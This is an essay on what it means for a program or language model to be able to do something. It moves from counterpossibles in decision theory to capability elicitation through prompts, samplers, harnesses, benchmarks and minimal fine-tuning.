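Soares and Fallenstein begin their two attempts to formalise counterpossibles with a game between two identical programs. Each program either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $2, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a program treats its own move as a variable it can set, and the other program's move as an independent event with probability *p* of cooperation. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth more whatever *p* is, so the program defects. Its copy defects for the same reason, and each gets $1.

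One of their attempts uses a graph in which one point represents the algorithm that both programs run. Setting this point to "cooperate" changes both moves and gives $2, while setting it to "defect" gives $1, so the program cooperates. If we had such graphs, outside observers could also use them to say that a program could have done something else, meaning that its algorithm gives another output wherever anyone runs it.

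But nobody knows how to construct these graphs in general. A general method would have to recognise the same algorithm in two programs written in different languages, and determine how a change in one algorithm affects others that don't refer to it. Suppose two chess programs by different makers usually choose the same moves. If one had castled, would the other have castled too? With an ordinary causal graph, we can find out by experiment how changing one variable affects another, but we can't run an experiment in which a fixed algorithm returns something it doesn't return.

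Their other attempt uses proof search. The procedure takes the texts of an agent and its environment, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one looks for an action that provably leads to it. As in Benson-Tilsen's result, this order protects an agent that uses the procedure to choose its own action.

It doesn't protect an observer who uses the procedure to evaluate another program. Suppose that High, Med and Low would pay $3, $2 and $1, and that a program always returns Low. The observer wants to know which action would have been best for the program. The procedure first looks for an action that provably leads to $3. If it tries Med before High, it finds a proof that Med leads to $3, because the program provably doesn't return Med and anything follows from the false assumption that it does. The procedure then wrongly reports that Med was the best action.

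An agent's own output depends on what it proves, so it can make a proof about its output false by acting against it. But the program that returns Low does so whatever the observer proves, and nothing prevents the observer from proving that it returns Low. Proof search therefore gives "could" a meaning for a program choosing its own output, but not for an observer judging another program. Soares and Fallenstein concede that a satisfactory general method for counterpossibles may not exist.

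### Holding a variable fixed during a run

Interventions work better when they are made from outside the program. To intervene on a program, as Icard defines it, we modify its text and run the new version. Extra instructions at the start set the chosen variable, and a check before every later instruction stops the program from changing it. Suppose that *U* stores the answer of the agent *A* in a variable before paying out, and that a spurious proof has led *A* to return 5. If an engineer holds the variable at 10, *U* pays $10. This doesn't contradict the fact that *A* still returns 5, because the altered version of *U* doesn't use *A*'s answer. Understood as a claim about that altered version, "It would have got $10 if it had taken the other bill" is no longer a counterpossible.

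Holding a variable fixed for the whole run can have unexpected effects. In one of Icard's examples, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each like to help him if he were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already on the way. Icard describes them with a short program, which in words is:

1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't on the way, Bea decides to go.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't on the way, Cam decides to go.
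3. If Bea has decided to go, Bea sets off.
4. If Cam has decided to go, Cam sets off.

At the start, Alf is fine and nobody is on the way. If we set only "Alf is in trouble" to true, both neighbours decide to go before either has left, so both set off. If we also hold "Bea is on the way" at true from the start, Cam stays at home. So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not. Under standard theories of counterfactuals, these statements can't both be true. Both can be true of a program, because what it does depends on when it reads a variable. An engineer who says what a program would have done therefore needs to say how long she held the variable fixed.

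Interventions can also leave the apparent randomness of a run unchanged. Icard simulates a race in which a tortoise starts one step ahead and moves one step at a time, while a hare stays put or jumps at random. In one run, the hare jumps one step, rests, and then jumps three steps, which brings it level with the tortoise at position 4. Without the first jump, it would not have caught up by then, because if we hold its position after the first turn at 0 and keep the later random choices, it reaches only 3.

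The engineer still has to decide which variables to hold fixed, and this can change the answer. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem runs the agent program twice, once to predict its choice and fill the opaque box, and once to find out what it takes. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. If we change only the second result to "both boxes", the payout is $1,001,000. No agent could earn that in this world, because both runs of the same program give the same answer. If we change both results, the payout is $1,000. Changing only the second result shows what the boxes contained on this occasion, but someone deciding which agent program to write needs to know the payout when both results change.

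### "My algorithm"

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, recommends changing both results. It tells an agent to consider what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Its defenders admit that they have no full theory of the counterpossibles this seems to require. Kocurek, who prefers causal decision theory, argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that functional decision theory usually doesn't need them.

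Kocurek's argument depends on an ambiguity in "my decision algorithm". Suppose that ticket number 7 wins a raffle. "If the winning number had been even" is impossible if it means that 7 would have been even, but possible if it means that another ticket would have won. Likewise, "if my algorithm had returned 10" may be about the particular function that the agent actually uses, which could not have returned 10, or about whichever function the agent would have been using, which could have been a different one. The second reading suits most people better, because they don't know which function describes their decisions. Kocurek thinks that this reading still gives the advice that defenders of the theory want.

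An agent needs the impossible reading only if it is certain which function it uses and would remain certain whatever the function returned. People are rarely in this position, but an AI system with access to its own source code might be. Kocurek suggests that such an agent reinterpret the words of the "if" part instead of imagining an impossible world. To suppose that function *f* returns 10, the agent considers interpretations of "*f*" on which this is true and works out what else is true on them.

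This also answers an objection about probability. If someone supposes that a statement and its negation are both true, each seems to get a probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the person may be using "not" in an unusual sense, while a theorist describing that person's beliefs can use it in the ordinary sense, in which the probabilities still add up to 1.

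An observer could reinterpret the words in the same way, so the proposal isn't limited to the program that is choosing. But the proposal doesn't settle which reinterpretations are reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, we could reinterpret the agent's function wherever it appears, or only where the agent takes the boxes, and the payouts would again be $1,000 and $1,001,000, respectively. Kocurek says that context has to determine which is reasonable, and that in a sense the problem of counterpossibles remains.

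### Whether there is a fact to find

Nobody has yet given a good theory of these "logical counterfactuals", and Jessica Taylor, who described the robot that reads its own source code, argues that nobody could give a complete one. If we suppose that a fixed program returns an output it doesn't actually return, and keep drawing conclusions, we eventually reach a contradiction. A theory could avoid this only by telling us where to stop. This is a good objection to reasoning about worlds in which the same text gives a different output, but it doesn't affect interventions, which change the program's text.

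Taylor's preferred alternative is policy-dependent source code, which lets the program's text vary with its action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach to learning agents. An agent that considers an action to which it gives no probability infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. If counterfactuals are defined this way, mutual cooperation can be stable in a single round of the game with the $2 and $3 payoffs. An agent that considers defecting can't simply assume that the other player would still cooperate, because the two players' policies may be related. Its conclusion depends on which universes it considers and how likely it takes each to be. The definition therefore describes what the agent would infer from the action, which may differ from what the action would cause in the actual world.

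Before she turned to policy-dependent source code, Taylor held that no counterfactual about an untaken action is real. On this view, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is only the series of actions an agent takes and observations it makes. While the agent is choosing, it hasn't determined what it will do, so it can work out what would follow from each action and pick the one with the best guaranteed result. Once it has worked out what its source code returns, all its conditionals about the other actions are trivially true because their antecedents are false. Slepnev's agents fit this description well.

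Taylor saw that this makes "could" relative to what someone knows. An action may be possible from the agent's point of view but not from that of someone with a faster computer, so it is hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. This is one reason she gave up the view.

The post *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, which its author published without endorsing, tries to show that this ignorance is universal. No general method can predict what every program will return. If a program could always compute its own choice in advance, for example, a programmer could make it do the opposite. The post suggests that "could" expresses this unknowability, both for the program and for everyone else. But as a commenter replied, the result only rules out a method that works for every program, and we can predict many particular programs perfectly. We know what the program that always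 returns Low will do, and an engineer can predict a compiler's output by running a copy of it.

Nonrealism seems right that if we hold a program's text and complete starting condition fixed and allow no intervention, there is nothing to discover about what would have followed from a different output. But an engineer who asks what an agent missed by taking the $5 bill is asking a different question, which she can answer by intervening on *U*.

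## What a model can do with other prompts, samples and tools

A language model that gets a problem wrong will often get it right if the user asks it to write out its working first. The weights are the same in both runs and only the starting condition has changed, so on the small-change reading the model could have got the problem right. Researchers call the search for such changes elicitation. They try other prompts, settings and tools, and sometimes other weights, to find out what a model can do. But the starting condition includes a prompt, which can contain almost any text, and a seed that fixes every random choice. If we let both vary without limit, the model can write anything.

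### Trying to add

In 2024, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted the old conditional analysis, "she would do it if she tried", to machine-learning models. They identify a language model with the function its weights compute. They call the prompt, the sampler and any surrounding software "background conditions", which can vary while the model stays the same.

A tester first has to decide what counts as success. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it gives their sum. A prompting strategy turns each query into a prompt. One strategy turns 23 and 34 into "What is 23 + 34?", and another produces a different prompt from the same pair.

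Harding and Sharadin reach their definition by rejecting simpler ones. They argue that a single success doesn't show that a model can do something. Their imagined program UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token at random with equal chances, might answer any question correctly by luck, but hardly any claim about its abilities would be true. Nor does a single failure show that an ability is missing, since someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still make mistakes in a badly lit room. On one of the simpler definitions, therefore, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably does X across many queries. They think most people in machine learning work with this definition.

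They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen these vases before and memorised which are forgeries, or he may be picking out the ones in bad condition, which happen to be the forgeries. BERT, an early language model, similarly did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

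They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which the following reliably holds across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X. They call the first half "trying", for convenience, and don't claim that the model has a will or intentions. They also offer a test for it:

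1. The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to X.
2. The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to X.

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt is instead "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model gives the right answer, but it would also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. If the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to give 57, a slight rewording will probably produce a different number, so the model fails the second part of the test.

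A model can pass the test and still give the wrong answer. A model that always forgets to carry will say that 38 + 47 is 75. It is trying to add but failing. In the terms used earlier for the threshold and hash programs, we can tell that a model is trying if its output is sensitive to the request and insensitive to everything else, and that it has succeeded if the output matches what was wanted.

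To test whether a model has a capability, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards every output where the model wasn't trying. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs.

A model that refuses to write a phishing email hasn't tried to write one, so its refusal doesn't count as a failure. Putting a few solved examples before a question mainly gets the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to show its working makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The same prompt may suit one model better than another, so Harding and Sharadin would compare models by looking for the best conditions for each. If a company adds a filter that blocks every harmful output, the model with the filter can't produce those outputs for a user. The model itself keeps its general ability to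 produce them, just as a glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile.

### What the tester throws away

A model that never tries satisfies the definition trivially. UNIFORM's outputs don't depend on the question, so the tester discards them all. No outputs remain that could count as failures, so the conditional holds. Harding and Sharadin say we should be wary when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, but they offer this as advice about evidence. It seems the definition itself should require a minimum amount of trying.

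Discarding outputs can also hide a weakness. Suppose a model answers 100 sums and gets 60 right however the tester words them. It guesses on the other 40, which are harder, and gives a different wrong answer to each when she replaces "+" with "plus". By the second part of the test, it wasn't trying on those 40, so she discards them and finds that it succeeded on 60 out of 60. A second model gets the same 60 right, but it doesn't carry digits in the other 40 and makes the same mistake whatever the wording. She discards none of its answers, so it succeeds on only 60 out of 100. Yet the first model doesn't seem any better at adding than the second.

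Harding and Sharadin could reply that the first model can add, but guesses when the sums are hard. Even if that is true, someone with a hard sum needs to know about the guessing. An evaluation that uses their method should therefore report how many outputs the tester discarded as well as the success rate on the rest.

They accept that the test has limits. It can't separate two abilities that always lead to the same outputs. In translation, nearly every change to the input matters, so there are few irrelevant changes to use in the second part of the test. Requiring the same output is also too strict for longer answers. If a user slightly rewords a request for a proof, the model will usually phrase the proof differently, so someone has to judge whether it is the same proof.

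The problem of Larry and his red candy also arises for models. A model that never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt, might succeed if it tried, but we would hesitate to say that it can produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest the repair that Mandelkern and colleagues made for people, which counts a model as able to do X if it would do X by trying some other available action. For a model that only produces text, they measure how available an action is by the total probability of the texts that would count as performing it. On that measure, nearly every action is available to some small degree.

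### Almost any text

Unless the sampler excludes low-scoring tokens, any token can come next. "The model could have written this" is then trivially true of nearly every text, if it means only that the text had some probability. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

Setting a minimum probability for exact texts doesn't help us decide what a model can write. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole text is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If we required a probability of at least one in a thousand, it would follow that the model could not have written the text it just wrote.

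A better measure is the total probability of all texts of a given kind, such as all correct proofs of a theorem. If a proof has 10,000 acceptable wordings and each has the probability just calculated, the total is about 27%. The model could then have proved the theorem in a sense that matters to someone who wants a proof, even though each wording was very unlikely. If the prompt is a question about Feynman's life, the total probability of all possible sonnets is presumably still negligible.

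### A hundred attempts

A low probability may be enough if the user can try again. Let *p* be the probability of success in one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent, as they nearly are if each has a new seed. The probability that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.01 and *k* is 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Whether that amounts to being able to do the task depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a success. If the output is a formal proof, a program can check all 100 attempts and keep any that is correct. If it is medical advice and nobody can tell good from bad, picking one of the 100 answers at random has only a 1% chance of success.

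As *k* grows, the probability approaches 1 for every *p* above zero. So "it would succeed eventually" is almost as uninformative as "it might succeed". A claim about repeated attempts has to include the number of attempts, and it should also account for guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a program that picks at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

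For some purposes, the user needs every attempt to succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. A model that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a mistake. Models with the same average success rate can also differ in how consistently they solve each problem. Suppose two models both score 50% on a test. The first always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while the second has an even chance on each. With four attempts per problem, the first solves 50% of the problems at least once and the same 50% every time. The second solves about 94% at least once but only about 6% every time.

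For dangerous tasks, a single success may be enough to matter, because an attacker can keep trying. Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability vary with the capability. They note that we may be concerned if a model produces something like hate speech in any situation at all.

### Prompts that contain the answer

Allowing any prompt also makes "could" trivial. A user can paste a proof into the prompt and ask for a copy, so the model would count as able to write any proof that someone has already written.

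For the compiler, limiting the number of changed characters was enough, because a sonnet is long. That limit doesn't work for short answers. If the question is whether some large number is prime, adding "say yes" to the prompt changes only a few characters.

Excluding prompts that contain the answer word for word is not enough. A user could write the sonnet backwards and ask the model to reverse it, which takes some ability, but not the ability to write sonnets. She could also give the model the main idea of a proof and leave it the routine steps. Completing such a proof is a capability, but a smaller one than finding the idea. Since hints vary in how much they help, the simplest solution is to include the hint in the claim, as in "the model can prove the theorem if someone tells it which lemma to use."

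Harding and Sharadin use their notion of trying to rule out copying, because a model that copies the answer isn't trying to work it out. This works for a prompt that tells the model to output 57. But they allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to prompts, including one that does the addition itself and writes the sum into the prompt. If the tester changes 23 to 24 before the prompting strategy runs, the new prompt will contain 58, and the model will copy it, so its output will change just as it would if the model were adding. To detect the copying, the tester has to change 23 to 24 in the finished prompt and leave the 57 unchanged.

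Another safeguard is to use one fixed instruction for many questions. An instruction of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, holds 8,000 bits, so it can't store the answers to 100,000 yes-or-no questions unless the answers follow some pattern. If a model gets nearly all of them right with that instruction, it isn't reading the answers from the prompt. The instruction might still explain a method, such as how to carry when adding. Then the test shows that the model can follow the method, but not that it already knew the method.

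When there is only one problem, we have to consider what the person writing the prompt knew. OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that every network that stays connected whichever single link is removed has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. It was a longstanding open problem, so nobody had a proof to put in the prompt. The prompt might still have contained useful ideas, but the model had to do more than copy a proof from it.

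The choice of prompt can also supply the answers, even if the tester doesn't know them when she writes the prompts. Suppose a program answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, with the wording of the prompt determining the tosses. On average, one prompt in 1,024 gets all ten right. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the best has a 62% chance of getting a perfect score, by the same formula as for repeated attempts, with prompts in place of seeds. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that suitable background conditions exist, so a tester who tries enough of them may find some that work by luck. She can guard against this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and testing it on another set of ten, where the coin-tossing program would again have one chance in 1,024 of a perfect score.

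With these restrictions, "the model can do X with a better prompt" is informative. It means that someone could write the prompt without first doing X, and that the prompt also works on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### The same luck with a different prompt

A tester who changes the prompt and the seed together can't tell which change made the difference to a particular answer. She can separate their effects by keeping the sampler's random numbers the same while she changes the prompt. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), by Chatzi and colleagues, describes a way to do this with the Gumbel-Max method. For each possible next token, the sampler adds a separate random number to the model's score for that token, then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token with exactly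 the probability that the model gives it.

Suppose the only tokens are A and B, and each token's score is the logarithm of its probability. The random numbers are 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B, and they stay the same for three prompts.

| Prompt | Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | A |
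| Second | 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | A |
| Third | 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.92 + 0.20 = −0.72 | −0.51 + 0.50 = −0.01 | B |

So with the third prompt the model would have written B, and this is a definite fact about the program, not a matter of chance. With the second prompt it would have written A again. Chatzi and colleagues use the first two pairs of probabilities to illustrate counterfactual stability, which means that if a change makes the actual token more likely relative to each of the others, the sampler still picks it.

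Other samplers lack this property. A common method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, in that order, and the number is 0.35. The sampler picks B, whose segment runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Now suppose a new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10, while the number stays the same. B is now more likely relative to both A and C, but the sampler picks A because A's segment now runs from 0 to 0.36.

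For any prompt, the two samplers produce any given token with the same probability as each other. Ordinary runs with fresh random numbers therefore can't distinguish them, however many runs there are, yet the two samplers can imply different answers about what the model would have written. An engineer with the program's source code and the seed can find the answer by checking which sampler the program uses and running it again.

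Someone who has only the finished text has to infer the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), by Ravfogel and colleagues, gives an algorithm for this. It is mainly used to work out how a given sentence would have read if the model had been altered internally, but the same reasoning applies to a change of prompt. Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so the answer is usually a probability. In the two-token example, suppose we know only that the model wrote A when A had a probability of 0.6. The third prompt gives A a probability of 0.4, and every random number that produces A with that prompt also produces A with the actual one. So the probability that the model would still have written A with the third prompt is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or two thirds, compared with 0.4 in a fresh run.

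*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always favours the token that actually appeared. That is right if we want to know what would have happened with the same luck, but it would mislead a user who wants to know what to expect from her next attempt. The method also has a problem with long texts, because the random numbers belong to positions in the text. If the new prompt leads the model to add one word near the beginning, the numbers that originally helped to pick "Queens" now apply to a different part of the sentence, and reusing them does little to keep the luck the same.

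For short answers, the method gives information that success rates leave out. Suppose a model solves a problem with 500 out of 1,000 seeds, and with 520 when the prompt adds "check each step". The new instruction might have turned 30 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, or it might have turned 270 failures into successes and 250 successes into failures. In the first case, the instruction would not have helped with most of the failures. In the second, it would have helped with more than half of them, but would also have turned half of the successes into failures.

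### One model, 70% and 100%

The software around a model, which engineers call a harness, is part of the starting condition too. It determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games, shows how much the harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

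*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses in which ARC Prize tests models on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

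OpenAI found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness of the time, the model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which none of the leading models on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

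GPT-6 Astra, the September model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness. This seems only partly right, because the adapter contains no information about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% when its reasoning was kept, although on a different set of games. Greater effort doesn't explain the gap between the two harnesses. The 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run (about $19,000 versus about $26,000), and Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none".

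So GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these games if it can see its own earlier reasoning. Harding and Sharadin would count this as the model's capability, since they look for the conditions in which each model does best, and these conditions don't supply the answers. The conditions are also close to those its users have, because OpenAI uses both settings in its products. But the standard harness also tests a real ability, since a model in it has to decide what will be worth remembering and write it down, as a person might before handing a job to a colleague. GPT-6.2 Astra can't yet do that well enough to solve all the games. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to, and it now reports both scores.

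Tools raise the same problem as prompts that contain the answer, because a tool may do the whole task. With a calculator, even a very weak model can multiply large numbers. One way to check is to give a weaker model the same tools. If it does equally well, the tools account for most of the performance. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools, including a maze solver for one game and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This is sensible, especially since the people who set the human baseline had no such help. But a maze solver the model wrote during the game is better evidence of what the model can do than one an engineer supplied.

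Many users may be unable to use a capability that appears only with the right setup. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, so it is most useful to people who know how to get good work out of it. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a user can do with it. The difference is largest where users have little control, as in customer-service systems that let people choose only from a fixed menu of questions.

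### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks measure the best that a model can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure how reliably models do easy things. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants.

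The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they solved every family of questions. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-in-four score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

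Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such questions because they lack the capability or because they use it inconsistently. The results suggest inconsistency for the five best models, since they succeeded on every family of questions at least once. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, because a model that can't see the steam and picks a number from one to five has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four tries. But guessing can't account for scores of 96% or more on a single try, so it could explain success on at most a few of the families.

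The scores don't measure how often these models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models tend to get wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore better for finding easy tasks that models do unreliably than for estimating how common those tasks are.

Someone who asks whether a model can count mugs usually wants the stricter standard, because she won't ask four times and check the answers against the picture. If she could pick out the right answer, she wouldn't need the model. Mathematicians with a proof checker need only one success, because the checker can pick out a correct proof. So it may be right to say that a model can prove a difficult theorem but that the same model, with the same weights, can't be relied on to count mugs.

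Some changes to the starting condition help more than others. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and giving models more time to reason improved answers that depended on visual perception far less than answers about text and symbols.

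## What a model can do after further or different training

Changing the prompt, the seed or the tools does not change a language model's weights. Further training does, and the model may then do things that no prompt got it to do before. Training normally begins with pretraining, in which a program adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is later training on much less material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

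If a model solves a problem only after fine-tuning, whether the original could have solved it depends on which changes to the weights we allow. A strict standard allows none, because the weights are part of the program's text. The fine-tuned model is then a different program, and its success is not evidence of what the original could do. If we allow any change, an engineer could replace the weights with those of a better model of the same shape, and the original would count as able to do whatever the better model does. Most researchers look for a standard in between, and say that fine-tuning sometimes reveals a capability the model already had and sometimes creates a new one.

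### Fifty poets

The difference between teaching a model new facts and getting it to give facts it already knew is clearest when the facts can't be worked out. Suppose a model fails a test on the birth years of 100 minor poets. An engineer fine-tunes it on the answers for fifty of them, and it then gets the other fifty right. Nobody can deduce one poet's birth year from another's, so the other fifty must already have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning only got the model to give them. If the model had learned only the fifty years in the training data, we would have no reason to think it had known any of them before.

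With skills, it is harder to tell whether training revealed an ability or created it. If an engineer trains a model on fifty sums and it then gets fifty others right, it may have been able to add already, or it may have learned the method from the examples. Researchers therefore look at how much training the model needed, assuming that revealing a skill takes less training than creating one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. The right answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. If a model can already produce all three, a single example may be enough to show it which one to give.

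The simplest measure of the amount of training is the number of examples, but examples differ greatly in how much they convey. One may be a single word and another a ten-page proof. Even a yes-or-no answer can remove 10 bits of uncertainty, if the learner is considering 1,024 possible rules and only one of them fits that answer. So when a model needs only a few examples, it may have had the skill already, or the examples may have been unusually informative.

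### Thirteen numbers

Another measure is the number of parameters (individual weights) that training adjusts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers trained only a small random selection of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance difference between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, a tiny share of the billions in a typical model, recovered 95%. Across several model families and kinds of task, the share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased. This pattern might offer a way to distinguish training that reveals an existing ability from training that teaches a new one.

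In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model Qwen2.5 with over seven billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. By adjusting only 13 numbers, they raised its score from 76% to 91%. Each number took up 16 bits, so the whole change fits in 208 bits, which is too few to store the answers to the test's 1,319 problems. Whatever the model used to solve them was almost entirely in the original weights. Some of it may have been memory, though, since Morris and colleagues mention signs that Qwen models were trained on similar problems in pretraining.

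Each of the 13 trained numbers sets the strength of a fixed pattern built from random numbers and the model's own weights, so changing one number shifts a great many weights at once. How many numbers are needed also depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, training 13 numbers brought the model to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suspect that this is because a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them all, whereas a reward records only whether the answer was right. If so, needing to train many parameters may reflect an inefficient training method rather than a missing skill.

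The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Elsewhere in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before further training, a figure from an earlier study with a different setup, and 91.8% after a 13-number change. Asking the questions differently or marking the answers less strictly might therefore have produced most of the 15-point gain in the first experiment without further training.

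### Measuring the change in bits

Prompts, examples and altered weights all take up space in a computer, so we can compare them by size. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the help of that model's weights:

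*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = the smallest length of any program *P* such that *P*, given *θ*, scores at least *δ* on *T*

Here *T* is the task, *δ* the score and *θ* the weights. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. This gives the kind of distance the small-change reading needs, except that the weights may now vary as well as the starting condition.

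A very short program can be enough to raise a model's score a lot. The three base models in the experiments scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help, and a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. But getting the best possible score from a base model can take a much longer program. The smallest model, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After its makers had given it their usual further training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved its score. That training included GSM8K's own practice problems, which could explain part of the change.

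Vergara-Browne and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to say how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial. They also know only upper limits on the length of the shortest program, because no general method can find it and there may always be a shorter one than theirs.

A short program can also supply information that the model lacks. The code of a four-digit lock takes about 13 bits, and a model that has never been given the code can't output it except by chance. The important quantity is the model's contribution, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure by subtracting the task's complexity given the model from its complexity without any model. For the lock, both are about 13 bits, so the model contributes nothing. For word problems, the complexity without a model is presumably enormous, so the model contributes nearly everything. Nobody knows how to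 estimate the complexity without a model, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the problems from scratch.

A further difficulty is that the definition puts no limit on running time. It therefore counts perfect chess as a simple task, because a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, even though it would run for longer than anyone could wait. A program that improves by playing against itself also receives very little information beyond the rules, yet it may become far stronger than anyone who could have taught it. If we measure only the information supplied, we have to say that its skill was there from the start.

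Measuring the computing used in training instead would count the self-play, but it would also count computing that achieves nothing useful. Training on random labels can use as much computing as training on good ones, and it teaches the model nothing that helps with new questions. A better training method can also bring the same starting model to the same result with a fraction of the computing.

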